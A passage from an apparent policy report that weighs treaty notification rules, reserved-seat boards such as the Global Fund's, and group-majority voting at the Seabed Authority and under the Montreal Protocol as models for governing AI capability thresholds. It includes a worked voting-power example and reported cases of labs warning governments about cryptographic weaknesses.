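The International Court of Justice considered what should happen after a state fails to notify in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina brought the case under a 1975 treaty on the river it shares with Uruguay, because the Espoo Convention did not bind either country. The treaty required a state planning works on the river to inform a joint commission. If the commission saw a risk of significant harm, the state had to notify its neighbour, which had 180 days to respond. Uruguay authorised two mills without following these steps. One company abandoned its site, but the other, the Finnish firm Botnia, began production in November 2007 while the case was pending.

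The Court ruled in April 2010 that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties (by 13 votes to 1) but not its duties to protect the river (by 11 votes to 3). It rejected Argentina's request to have the mill dismantled and held that declaring the breach was sufficient redress.

One part of the judgment was more favourable to notified states. The Court held that Uruguay could not authorise or build a mill during notice and negotiation. Once the negotiating period ended without agreement, Uruguay could go ahead at its own risk. The duty to consult therefore included a temporary standstill. A similar rule could be valuable for AI, even if it lasted only two weeks, because otherwise a company could release a model while governments were still writing their replies. But somebody would have to enforce the standstill at the time, whereas the Court ruled more than two years after the mill opened.

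### When the notified state decides: the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety (2000) gives the notified state much more power. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism, such as a genetically modified seed, that will enter the environment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing country. That country has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to reach a decision. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It can also extend the deadline or ask for more information, and time spent waiting for that information doesn't count toward the 270 days.

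The importing country's silence does not count as consent. It may refuse even when the science is uncertain, and it can make the exporter carry out the risk assessment and pay for it. Similar rules for AI would let a country like Barbados demand evidence about a model without first building a laboratory.

A similar rule for AI would let each state decide whether a company could offer a new model in its territory. Nigeria could approve a model that Barbados refused. Pakistan, which fears that a few powers will become gatekeepers, would make its own decision about each model. The rule could also work if a frontier state did not join. The United States never joined the Cartagena Protocol, but American exporters still have to satisfy the import laws of countries that did.

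The time limits, however, are too long for AI. The 270-day period is ten times as long as the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release, and a company might have replaced the model before the importing country decided. A shorter period would help, but there is a more basic problem. Refusing an import protects a country only if the danger arrives with the import. Seeds mostly have to enter a country to spread there, but a criminal elsewhere could use a model to attack a hospital in Barbados even if Barbados had refused to admit the model. Barbados would then lose the model's benefits while remaining exposed to much of its risk.

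### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses first

No treaty obliges a frontier state to warn other governments about a dangerous model, although companies must report some models to the European Commission. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. With no treaty requiring wider notice, they had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

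*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the private talks began in the summer and involved the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

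Britain also heard about the discovery before the public did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was valid but referred questions about who had made it to the NSA.

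On 2 December, three American agencies told the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). European Union governments worried that Washington had not fully informed them, according to Ayna.az's *Avropa yeni kibertəhlükəsizlik təhdidlərindən qorxur* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Officials had to assess the risk and calm the public without much reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel expected Europeans to receive important details late. Some of these governments have capable cyber agencies, so the delay had more to do with their relationship to Washington than with technical skill, and Barbados was presumably no better placed to get the details early.

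It is hard to tell how long the American head start lasted because the companies are withholding their exact discovery timelines. There were reasonable grounds to start with a small group. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and an early leak could have helped attackers before defenders had begun to replace the weak systems.

But Constantin reports that the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause the work, and that it has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA is now considering tighter restrictions, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). The US government therefore holds more authority over thresholds than the Astra case suggested, and other states may not know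 when it uses that authority. A duty to notify would have to cover decisions by governments as well as findings by companies.

The Espoo Convention might not have changed any of this. It lets countries apply national laws that protect commercial secrets and national security, and the United States could easily have relied on that exception. A treaty on AI would need a narrower exception, and the Cartagena Protocol offers a useful precedent. Under the protocol, an exporter can ask a government to keep commercial details confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans.

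### Choosing the event that triggers notice

An Espoo-style duty for AI could begin at several points. Earlier notice leaves more time for objections, but less is known about the model at that stage.

| Trigger | What a notice could report | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Planned compute, developer and location | Nobody has tested the model, and many will prove harmless |
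| Provisional test result | A suspected capability and the evidence still missing | The developer controls when and how it tests |
| Internal use | Early findings and security inside the company | Outsiders may not know that use has begun |
| Planned release | A firm finding and the proposed safeguards | Little time remains to change the decision |

Release alone would be a poor trigger, because the encryption weaknesses came from models that nobody had released. Combining two of the other triggers would be better, as Espoo combines a list with a judgment about impact. A training run above an agreed amount of compute would require a brief notice. A test result that left a developer unable to rule out a dangerous capability would require a fuller notice and start the consultation period. Under this rule, consultation on Astra would have begun with OpenAI's first warning rather than its firm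 designation.

The developer's own government would also need to know about the result before it could notify other states. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US government's access to frontier models is voluntary, and that the NSA wants access to all of them, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. An international duty to notify would therefore probably require domestic reporting to be compulsory.

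### Deciding who is affected and what to tell them

The Espoo Convention requires a country planning a project to notify the states it believes the project may harm. This can work for a canal with one or two neighbours. It would be a bad rule for AI, because the United States would decide whether Kenya was exposed to an American model.

The simplest answer would be to treat every state as affected and send them all the first notice at the same time. This could be quick, since governments already have to report certain disease events to the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Consultation is harder, because a company cannot hold nearly 200 separate discussions in the few weeks before a release. States could reply jointly through regional groups, while those with a particular exposure, such as states whose hospitals run the vulnerable software, could ask for direct talks.

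A notice to every government would be almost as exposed as a public announcement, so it could contain only what its senders were willing to make public. For a cyber capability, it could give the developer's name, the threshold in question, whether the finding was provisional, the planned release date, the safeguards and what recipients should do. It should leave out the security flaws themselves and the methods for finding them.

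The American warning of 2 December did some of this. The agencies did not describe the weaknesses, but the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Even this advice carries some risk, because attackers can infer from it that a weakness exists and perhaps where to look. The risk was much lower in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production.

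Biological notices would have to be vaguer, because a government can't protect its population from a pathogen the way it can replace an encryption method. Naming the pathogen that a model had helped to design might help an attacker far more than a health ministry. A safer notice would give the level of danger, the safeguards on the model and general advice on preparing laboratories and hospitals. Barbados could act on that advice, but it would have to take the developer's word for how dangerous the model was.

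## Reserved seats for groups of countries: the Global Fund board

A state that receives notice of a dangerous model can object but cannot vote on what happens next. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives the countries that receive its money votes on its board, and donors cannot pass anything without some support from the receiving side. The fund, which dates from 2002, raises money mostly from rich governments and pays for treatment and prevention in more than 100 countries. There are too many of these countries for each to have its own seat, so they share constituency seats, each with a holder who speaks and votes for a group.

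### Twenty votes in two groups

Under the by-laws of the Global Fund (2022), the board has twenty voting members, split into two groups of ten. The implementer group is named after the countries and organisations that carry out the programmes. It has seven seats for developing countries, one for each of the World Health Organization's six regions and an extra one for Africa. The other three are for civil society, including one for people living with HIV or from communities affected by tuberculosis or malaria. The donor group has eight seats for donors, one for business and one for private foundations.

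The board tries to reach consensus first. If it cannot, any voting member can call a vote, and the motion then needs two-thirds of the members present in each group. Some treaty bodies also use this kind of rule, called a group majority. The board needs at least six members from each group to do business. When all ten members of a group are present, seven must vote in favour, so four can block the motion. Four can also block it when nine are present, and three can when six, seven or eight are present. Members can block a motion by abstaining, because the rule counts all members present.

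A motion could therefore have the support of all ten donors and six implementers, or 80% of the board, and still fail. To block a motion, the United States needs three allies in the donor group, and the two African seats need two in the implementer group. The seven developing-country seats are enough to pass a motion in the implementer group without civil society, but the three civil-society members can block it if one of those seven joins them.

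The board can also act on a "no-objection" basis, under which a motion passes unless four members of either group object. The by-laws make an exception for motions *not* to fund something, which pass unless four members of *each* group object, so blocking a refusal to fund takes eight members instead of four.

These rules have hardly changed lately. The latest amendment listed in the by-laws is from May 2022, and a Global Fund paper from February 2026 applies the same two-thirds test to choosing a new executive director. Some implementing countries asked in July 2026 for a review of who sits on the board, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026), but the two measures the Global Fund (2026) announced after that meeting concerned risk and procurement. The board still had twenty voting seats in December. A bigger change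 could come from outside. Health ministries have begun a joint reform of the global health bodies, with options due in May 2027, as Global Policy Forum's *The battle for global health supremacy* describes.

### How a constituency works from the inside

Each constituency chooses its board member in its own way, usually for two years. Each constituency also has an alternate, who can stand in for the member, and a "focal point", who passes information around the group. The Global Fund's *Board* web page lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany as each having their own seat, while Canada shares one with Switzerland and Australia.

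Each African seat represents far more countries. In November 2023, Aidspan, an organisation that monitors the fund, counted 22 countries sharing the Eastern and Southern Africa seat and 24 sharing the West and Central Africa seat. South Africa's deputy health minister now holds the Eastern and Southern seat, with an alternate from Tanzania, and Nigeria's health minister holds the West and Central seat, with an alternate from the Central African Republic. Holders do not have to be officials; the Western Pacific's representative, for example, runs the health programme of a theatre company in Vanuatu.

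*Global constitutionalism, applied to global health governance* (2016) compares countries' shares of the board's votes. The United States had 5%. Burundi shared its seat with 19 other countries, so it had about 0.25%. Some 20 high-income countries had as many votes as about 170 others. Brazil and China were on the recipients' side, although neither was any longer a normal recipient. A country can thus stay in a group after the reason for putting it there no longer applies, which would be more serious if the group were "states that build no frontier AI".

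To speak for two dozen governments, a seat holder has to consult them, which costs money. In 2009 the fund's board agreed to give each implementer constituency up to $80,000 a year toward this cost, a limit later raised to $100,000. According to the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the adequacy of the resources available to implementer constituencies* (2015), the ten constituencies had just over $2 million between them in 2014, about a third of it from outside the fund. Between 2012 and 2014 they spent 75% of their grants from the fund on travel and consultation, 21% on staff and offices, and 4% on communication and training.

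Constituencies received equal grants, but the money paid for less consultation in some regions than in others. The inspectors estimated that contacting every capital and holding one regional meeting would cost about $61,000 in West and Central Africa but $22,000 in South East Asia. Many constituencies also lacked translations, since the board works mainly in English. The inspectors recommended funding constituencies according to need.

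The two African constituencies have gone further and share a permanent office. African health ministers and other officials decided to create it in 2012, and it opened in Addis Ababa in 2017, according to the African Constituency Bureau (2022). Its staff brief the board members, draft their statements and organise a yearly meeting of the member countries. The office prepares African governments to bargain with donors, but most of its money has come from the Global Fund itself and two donors, the Gates Foundation and a French programme called L'Initiative. No African government had contributed by the end of 2022.

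### What influence the seats have had

The best evidence on the African Constituency Bureau comes from joint evaluations by two of its funders, the Gates Foundation and L'Initiative. According to the bureau's own summary, 94% of the national committees that oversee the fund's grants were satisfied with how the bureau prepared for board meetings, but 53% thought representation had only "moderately" helped African constituencies get the decisions they wanted. The evaluators credited the African members with winning other constituencies' support during talks on how to divide money between the three diseases. These are mostly opinions from people the bureau serves, and they cannot show which decisions would have gone differently without it.

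Morrow Sodali's *The Global Fund 2023-24 Governance Performance Assessment* (2024) covered the whole board and drew on a survey of 128 people, 49 interviews and observation of a board meeting. Donors typically had teams to read the long meeting papers and prepare positions, while implementers usually did not. Participants had the impression that implementers spoke up less, but both groups felt able to take part in decisions in a balanced way.

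Respondents rated statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2. They agreed most that their own constituency contributed effectively to meetings (1.31) and least that board members put the fund's interests ahead of their constituency's (0.07). Many members read out prepared statements. This protects the people they represent from a member who might improvise against their interests, but it makes discussion hard because members can't respond to new arguments. Much of the real exchange had therefore moved to informal settings. Two-year terms also left the board with little institutional memory.

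African governments have tried and failed to get more seats. Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues (2025), in *It is time to increase Africa’s governmental representation on the governing board*, point out that the two African constituencies receive 71% of the fund's allocations but have 10% of the votes. A first attempt in 2014 ended quickly, and a second, between October 2023 and July 2024, never reached the board's formal agenda. Donors were lukewarm, and so were civil-society members, who vote in the same group as the African governments. Some thought the African constituencies should make better use of the seats they had. Nalugala and colleagues are arguing for a third seat and do not measure what the existing two achieve, but their account is good evidence that the implementers do not act as a bloc.

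The donors' reluctance is a little odd given the voting rule. An eleventh implementer seat would take no formal power from the donors, because a motion would still need two-thirds of the donor group. It would mainly reduce the weight of the other implementers. African members would hold three of the eleven seats and need only one ally to block a motion, while civil society's share would fall from three votes in ten to three in eleven.

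A board decision in February 2026 is the clearest sign that the rule can bind a powerful member. The board approved $260 million for "catalytic investments", a budget that pays partly for work on human rights. The United States, the fund's largest donor, did not support it, according to anonymous sources in Djoko Kamgain's *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting* (2026). If they are right, the United States lost because it could not find, or did not seek, three allies among the other nine members of its group.

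### Gavi and the Pandemic Fund

A board with reserved seats does not have to be divided into equal groups. In 2008 Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, adopted a board with five seats for donor governments and five for developing-country governments, so neither group had a majority. It also had seats for United Nations agencies, the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, vaccine makers, researchers, civil society and nine independent individuals.

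The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, instead gave contributor and recipient countries equal numbers of board seats. Early plans in 2022 leaned towards a board led by the contributors, but civil-society groups and governments in poorer countries objected that this would repeat the unequal treatment they had met during COVID-19. The founders called the recipient countries "co-investors" because those countries also spend their own money on preparing for pandemics.

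| Board | Donor governments' votes | Recipient countries' votes | Other votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund | 8 | 7 | 5 (civil society, business, foundations) |
| Gavi, 2008 design | 5 | 5 | 17 (agencies, industry, independents and others) |
| Pandemic Fund, 2022 design | 9 | 9 | 3 (civil society, foundations) |

Gavi counted all votes in a single pool and required two-thirds when consensus failed, so at full attendance it took ten of the 27 votes to block a decision. Its five developing-country members could not block one alone, whereas four implementers can on the Global Fund's board. Independent members like Gavi's could still be useful on an AI panel, because people with no company or government to defend may judge test results more fairly. But they would give Barbados expertise it does not control rather than a vote.

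### Forming the groups for an AI threshold panel

Suppose a panel of twenty had the power to define capability thresholds, with ten seats for states that build frontier AI and ten for states that do not. The first difficulty is deciding which states belong in the frontier group. If it contained only the United States and China, a two-thirds majority of the group would require both, so each would have a veto. If it also included eight states with smaller AI industries or important suppliers, such as France, Japan and the Netherlands, the United States and China together would still need two allies to block a decision. They would presumably insist on the smaller group, because the larger one would leave them open to the kind of defeat that the United States apparently suffered in February.

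Business has a vote in the Global Fund's donor group, but an AI developer such as OpenAI could not reasonably vote on the capability threshold for its own model.

The other ten seats would be easiest to assign by region, because governments already work in regional groups. However, this can put governments that disagree in the same seat. The Global Fund gives Nigeria and South Africa separate seats, which would suit their different positions on AI. Argentina and Barbados share a seat, though, and one vote could not represent both Javier Milei's government and Mia Mottley's.

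Grouping countries by exposure would bring together those with similar worries, such as small islands with one main hospital and few backup systems. But a country's exposure to a cyberattack may be quite different from its exposure to an engineered virus. An official ranking of the most vulnerable states would also interest attackers.

Countries could also be grouped on a third basis, technical capacity, and it may be best for each group to include countries with different levels of it. At the International Monetary Fund, Canada has long represented Barbados and other Caribbean states. A similar AI constituency could rely on Canadian evaluators, who would be expensive for Barbados to hire. But Canada always holds the IMF seat, and under the same arrangement Barbados might get little beyond good briefings. Rotating the seat would help, as would requiring its holder to record any member's dissent.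 On balance, regional seats with shared technical staff seem most workable, provided that the Caribbean does not have to share a seat with Argentina. The Global Fund's grants would be a poor guide to the budget, because $100,000 might cover one good evaluator but not travel.

The panel would also need a rule for what happens when its two groups disagree. If a release required both groups' approval, four members from states without frontier developers could block a model they distrusted. If stopping a release required both groups' agreement, those four could not stop it alone, and four frontier members could protect any model. The Global Fund's special treatment of refusals to pay is a useful precedent because it shows that a board can set different defaults for different motions. An AI panel might make a two-week pause easy to start but hard to extend.

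Constituency seats suit some powers over thresholds better than others. A holder could consult 24 governments about the wording of a biological threshold over several months. Consulting them about one model in the few weeks Astra's timetable allowed would be much harder, and the holder might have to keep the evidence secret from the governments the seat represents. For urgent matters between meetings, the Global Fund lets its chair and vice-chair act together, and the two posts alternate between the groups every three years. They must explain the urgency to the board immediately. If they disagree, the chair decides, so on an AI panel one group's nominee could make the final decision on every urgent case for three years.

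### Sharing money and accepting limits

The two cases differ most in what the powerful members give up. Donors to the Global Fund share control over money they have decided to give, and because each sets its own pledge, it knows the most it can lose. A frontier state would share control over what its companies may build and sell. It could not cap its losses, since a single vote might hold back a model worth billions of dollars or, as its government might see it, let a rival take the lead.

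Donors still have some control, because everyone on the board knows that a donor that loses a vote can pay less next time. According to GFAN (2025), a network of the fund's supporters, in May 2025 the United States had neither paid the last part of its pledge nor promised to, and the board was discussing cuts to grants already under way. *Is global health security worth 0.01% of our gross domestic product?* (2025) argues that voluntary contributions create an unhealthy balance of power because contributors can threaten to withdraw, and proposes agreed contributions from every country instead.

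But when a donor withholds money, the fund keeps operating on a smaller budget. The Developing Country NGO Delegation reports that by July 2026 the fund had $12.68 billion for its next round of grants, against an estimated need of $18 billion. That still pays for a great deal of treatment. By contrast, an AI panel that lost the United States would lose its authority over most of the models it was created to judge, even though those models would be just as dangerous as before.

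Donors also need the implementers to run the clinics. Frontier states depend less on the countries they would share authority with. They may want access to those countries' markets, or a promise not to host training runs that break the rules, but Barbados alone has little to offer on either.

The design would probably transfer most easily to resources that frontier states donate. The United States and China could give money and computing power to a fund for independent testing. Two equal groups could then decide which dangers to test for and who should run the tests, and neither country would risk more than it had contributed. Such a board could pay to test a model's safeguards in Swahili, but it could not stop the model's release.

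## Votes counted by group: the International Seabed Authority and the Montreal Protocol

The Global Fund divides its board into two equal groups. Two older regimes also count votes by group, but less evenly. Their work is closer to setting AI thresholds than funding medicines is, because both set technical limits that governments have to revise as knowledge changes. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, has a council with four groups of different sizes. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has two groups, and a vote can bind countries that opposed the decision.

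### Four chambers for the seabed

The International Seabed Authority has more than 170 members, which elect a Council of 36. The rules for Council seats and voting come from an agreement that the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1994, after rich countries had objected to the original terms. Four members come from the largest consumers or importers of the minerals found on the seabed, four from the eight biggest investors in seabed mining, and four from the main exporters of those minerals. Six more are developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries, and the last eighteen are chosen to balance seats among regions. Consumers, investors and exporters each form a voting chamber, and the developing states among the other 24 members form a fourth. A rich country with a regional seat belongs to no chamber, but its vote still counts in the Council's total.

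The Council tries to reach consensus first. If it cannot, a substantive decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and fails if a majority in any one chamber opposes it. When all 36 members vote, a proposal needs 24 votes, so any 13 members can stop it. Three of the four members in the investor chamber can also stop it, even if everyone else is in favour. A set of members that can defeat a proposal however the others vote is called a blocking coalition. France, Germany and South Korea will hold three of the four investor seats in 2027, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), so those three governments will be a blocking coalition.

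Countries can move between chambers. Before each election, the members list the states that meet each chamber's criteria, which for consumers means their share of world consumption or imports over the last five years with available figures. A state that qualifies for several chambers can sit in only one. Similar lists for AI, based on recent training runs, would show when India had become a state with a frontier developer. But one seat in the consumers' chamber is reserved for the country that had the largest economy when the seabed regime began in 1994, if that country wants it. That country is the United States, which has never joined. Italy won a seat in the chamber in July 2026 on the understanding that it would give the seat up if the United States joined.

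The Council must adopt the mining regulations by consensus rather than under the two-thirds rule, so a single member can hold them up.

### When an expert recommendation stands

A company that wants to explore or mine the seabed submits a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission, made up of 41 experts elected by the Council, reviews the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend it. If it does, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council takes no decision within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

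That majority is very hard to assemble. Suppose 34 of the 36 members vote to reject a mine, and the other two both sit in the investors' chamber. That chamber is then split two against two, so it has no majority for rejection and the mine goes ahead. In the extreme case, 21 experts and two governments could approve a mine that 34 governments oppose. If the experts recommend against a plan, or make no recommendation, the Council can still approve it under the ordinary two-thirds rule.

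The agreement counts only members "present and voting", which normally leaves out those who abstain. It therefore seems doubtful that two abstentions in a small chamber would have the same effect as two votes, as *Rationale for the ISA Council* (2023) warns. That briefing, from Pew Charitable Trusts, which wants tighter controls on seabed mining, is more persuasive when it explains that negotiators in 1992 wanted the rule to stop governments from refusing, for political reasons, an applicant whom the experts had found qualified. The negotiators assumed that the Council would write the criteria and the experts would only apply them. But the Council has not finished the regulations for commercial mining, so experts who recommended a mine today would largely have to supply their own criteria. Germany and the Netherlands proposed in 2023 that the Council tell the experts to report on any such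 application without making a recommendation. China, Norway and Japan were among the members that worried about interfering with the experts' work.

An AI council could use this structure to favour caution. Governments would define the biological threshold, and a panel of evaluators with access to the secret test results would judge each model. A determination that a model had crossed it would stand unless a special majority rejected that determination. Barbados could benefit from this protection without seeing the evidence, but it would have to trust the panel. OpenAI calls its own determinations a "holistic judgment", so the evaluators would have a lot of discretion even if every government agreed on the definition.

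### Adjustments that bind everyone

Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment". Every party must receive the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and can vote only as a last resort. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries listed under Article 5 and a majority of all the other parties. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the parties, so they could reach two-thirds on their own, but they would still need a majority of the richer group to pass an adjustment.

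The original 1987 rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the most weight to the countries with the largest chemical industries, much as tying AI votes to computing power would favour the countries with the most data centres. An amendment agreed in London in 1990, which UNEP (the UN Environment Programme) reproduces, replaced the consumption test with the two group majorities.

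An adjustment binds all parties, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice, according to the treaty text quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. This makes it far stronger than a UN General Assembly resolution. Adding a new chemical to the treaty, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could similarly let a group majority change the level of an existing cyber threshold for everyone, but require each state's consent to a threshold for an entirely new kind of danger.

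The procedure is slow for AI. An adjustment takes at least a year, with six months' notice beforehand and a six-month delay afterwards. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997) records that one set, agreed in September 1997, entered into force on 4 June 1998. Governments would have had just enough time to use this procedure to revise OpenAI's definition of "Critical" before the first warning about Astra, but not to judge Astra itself.

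### Votes that follow money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, counts both states and money in its council's formal votes. GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2025) requires support from 60% of the participating countries and from countries that have given 60% of total contributions. Donors responsible for more than 40% of the money can therefore block a decision, and so can more than 40% of the countries, however little they have paid. Most countries share a council member, as on the Global Fund's board, but a GEF council member can cast each country's vote separately. Under this rule, Argentina and Barbados could share a seat and vote on opposite sides.

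The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counts all its members' votes together. Each member gets the same small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota, the sum it pays in, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and Barbados less than 0.1%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can be outvoted. But changing the quotas or amending the IMF's charter takes 85% of the votes, so the United States can block either on its own.

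In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that shifted votes towards China, India and other growing economies. Because of this veto, the reform could not take effect until the United States accepted it, and Congress did not agree until December 2015. An AI council with similar rules could find its voting weights equally hard to change, because the state that gained most from them could block the change.

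### A worked example: thirty states and one threshold

Suppose that an AI threshold council has 30 members, of which four are frontier states and 26 are non-developing states. It could count votes in three ways:

- **One state, one vote.** A proposal needs two-thirds of the members, or 20 votes.
- **Weights by compute.** A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, which members hold in proportion to their computing power. State A has 60%, State B has 20%, States C and D have 8% each, and the other 26 share the remaining 4%.
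- **Group majority.** A proposal needs 20 votes, including a majority of the frontier states and a majority of the others, as under the Montreal Protocol.

A majority of four is three, so the third rule requires votes from at least three frontier states. The separate majority among the 26 adds no further requirement here, because any proposal with 20 votes must have at least 16 from that group, which is more than half.

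The number of votes a state holds can be a poor guide to its influence. Lionel Penrose and later John Banzhaf measured voting power as the chance that one member's vote decides the outcome if every other member votes by coin flip. Under the compute rule, State A's vote is decisive whenever at least one of the other three frontier states votes yes, which happens in seven cases out of eight. State B's vote is decisive only when A votes yes and C and D both vote no, or one case in eight. The same is true of C and D, so B has no more power than either, despite having two and a half times as many votes. The 26 smaller members have no power, because their combined 4% cannot raise A's 60% to two-thirds.

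| Rule | Who can pass a proposal | Who can block it | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | Any 20 members | Any 11 members | 3.7% for every member |
| Weights by compute | State A with at least one other frontier state | State A alone, or B, C and D together | 87.5% for A; 12.5% each for B, C and D; zero for the rest |
| Group majority | 20 members, including at least three frontier states | Any two frontier states, or any 11 members | 4.2% for each frontier state; 2.1% for each of the others |

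These coalitions are the same whether a proposal would tighten or loosen a threshold, but the result depends on which states want which change. In the first case, the four frontier states want a looser threshold and the other 26 want a tighter one. With one state, one vote, the 26 can tighten the threshold and the four cannot loosen it. With votes weighted by compute, the four can loosen it and the 26 cannot tighten it. Under the group majority, neither side can change the threshold.

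The speeches at the UN in September suggest that the 26 would not all vote together. If 16 of them sided with the four frontier states, perhaps because they wanted access to better models, the threshold would loosen under any of the three rules, and a state like Barbados could not prevent it. If instead 17 of them joined three frontier states to tighten the threshold, the group majority would let them outvote the fourth, even if it were the United States, but the compute rule would not.

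The coin-flip index does not account for any of this, because it treats each vote as random and real governments have allies and rivals. It is most useful for finding members like the 26 in the compute system, who have votes but can never change a result.

The Montreal Protocol requires a majority of each group to vote in favour, so a two-two split among four frontier states would block a proposal. The seabed rule requires only that no chamber has a majority against, so the same split would let the proposal pass if it had two-thirds overall. If the United States and China were two of the four, they could together block any proposal under the Montreal rule, but would need a third frontier state to do so under the seabed rule.

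### What happens when nobody wins

When requiring group majorities makes decisions hard to reach, the outcome of a failed vote matters a lot. The most familiar default is to keep the old rule. For AI, which side this favours would depend on the type of threshold. Because algorithms keep improving, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below an unchanged compute threshold each year. An unchanged capability threshold would cover more models over time, because more of them would reach the stated ability. States that want strict rules might therefore accept deadlock over a biological capability threshold but worry about deadlock over a compute threshold.

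The default could also be the experts' proposal, as it is for mining plans. Suppose that in the 30-member council, an expert panel's proposed threshold took effect unless 20 members, including a majority of each group, rejected it. If the panel proposed a tighter threshold, the four frontier states would need 16 allies to defeat it, and eleven states without frontier developers could keep it in place. Without that default, any two frontier states could have blocked the same threshold. But if the panel proposed a looser one, all 26 states without frontier developers could not defeat it unless three frontier states joined them. The default strengthens whichever side the experts agree with, so governments would probably fight hard over who chose the experts. Something like this may already have happened at the Seabed Authority, whose expert commission grew from 15 members to 41.

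A council's failure to agree could also leave no limit in place, for instance if a threshold lapsed every two years unless members renewed it. Such clauses appeal to governments that worry about outdated rules, but under a group majority any two frontier states could end the threshold by declining to vote for renewal. Under the reverse default, no company could release a model above a certain level without the council's approval. Eleven non-developing states could then block a release, as could two frontier states, which might do so to keep a rival's product off the market.

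The seabed regime began close to this strict default, since a company needs the Authority's approval to mine. To stop members from blocking mining by prolonging the talks indefinitely, the 1994 agreement lets a state whose company intends to apply ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan using whatever principles exist. IISD reports that Nauru made this request on 25 June 2021. The Council missed the deadline, and talks on the regulations will continue into 2027, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). The Authority has still not authorised any commercial mining.

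So far, delay has suited the governments that want to protect the seabed, and 46 of the Authority's members now support a moratorium or a precautionary pause. With AI, delay would work against governments that want limits, because no company needs international permission to train or release a model. If an AI council spent years looking for consensus, companies would keep releasing models.

The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) scheduled a 50% cut from 1986 levels in the use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, to take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents therefore needed a large coalition, while countries with a little over a third of consumption could protect the cut. An AI treaty could schedule reductions in a compute cap like Miotti and Wasil's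 in the same way, so that governments would need to agree only to stop the next reduction. The size of each reduction would be partly a guess, though, because nobody can forecast algorithmic progress precisely.

### How often governments actually vote

Governments rarely vote under these rules. By most accounts, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have never voted on an adjustment. The GEF also normally works by consensus. Its *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023) contains a draft decision that provided for approving that year's changes to its founding text by consensus.

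When the pandemic prevented meetings in 2020 and 2021, the Seabed Authority's Council used a silence procedure, in which a decision passes if no member objects by a deadline. Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs records that the Council approved an exploration plan this way for a company that Jamaica sponsored. A silence procedure could work well for uncontroversial AI notices because it is quick and needs no meeting. It is less suitable for contested determinations because a small ministry may not read the papers in time to object.

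A dispute in July 2026 better illustrates how an unused voting rule can affect bargaining. Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, asked to extend its exploration contract. The Authority was already asking contractors whether they had met their obligations, and a sister company had applied to mine under American law instead. Greenpeace, which attends as an observer, questioned whether the contractor had acted in good faith. But the experts had recommended the extension, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* (2026) reports that the Council approved it as recommended. Neither of the Bulletin's reports mentions a vote.

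France, Germany, Spain and several others did put on record that the approval would not limit any later action arising from the inquiry. The reports do not show that these governments wanted to reject the extension, or that they had counted the votes. Still, such a statement is about as much as a sceptical government could hope for when the treaty favours approval and a formal rejection would probably need a majority in all four chambers. States without frontier AI developers might often end up in the same position on an AI council if the default favoured release.

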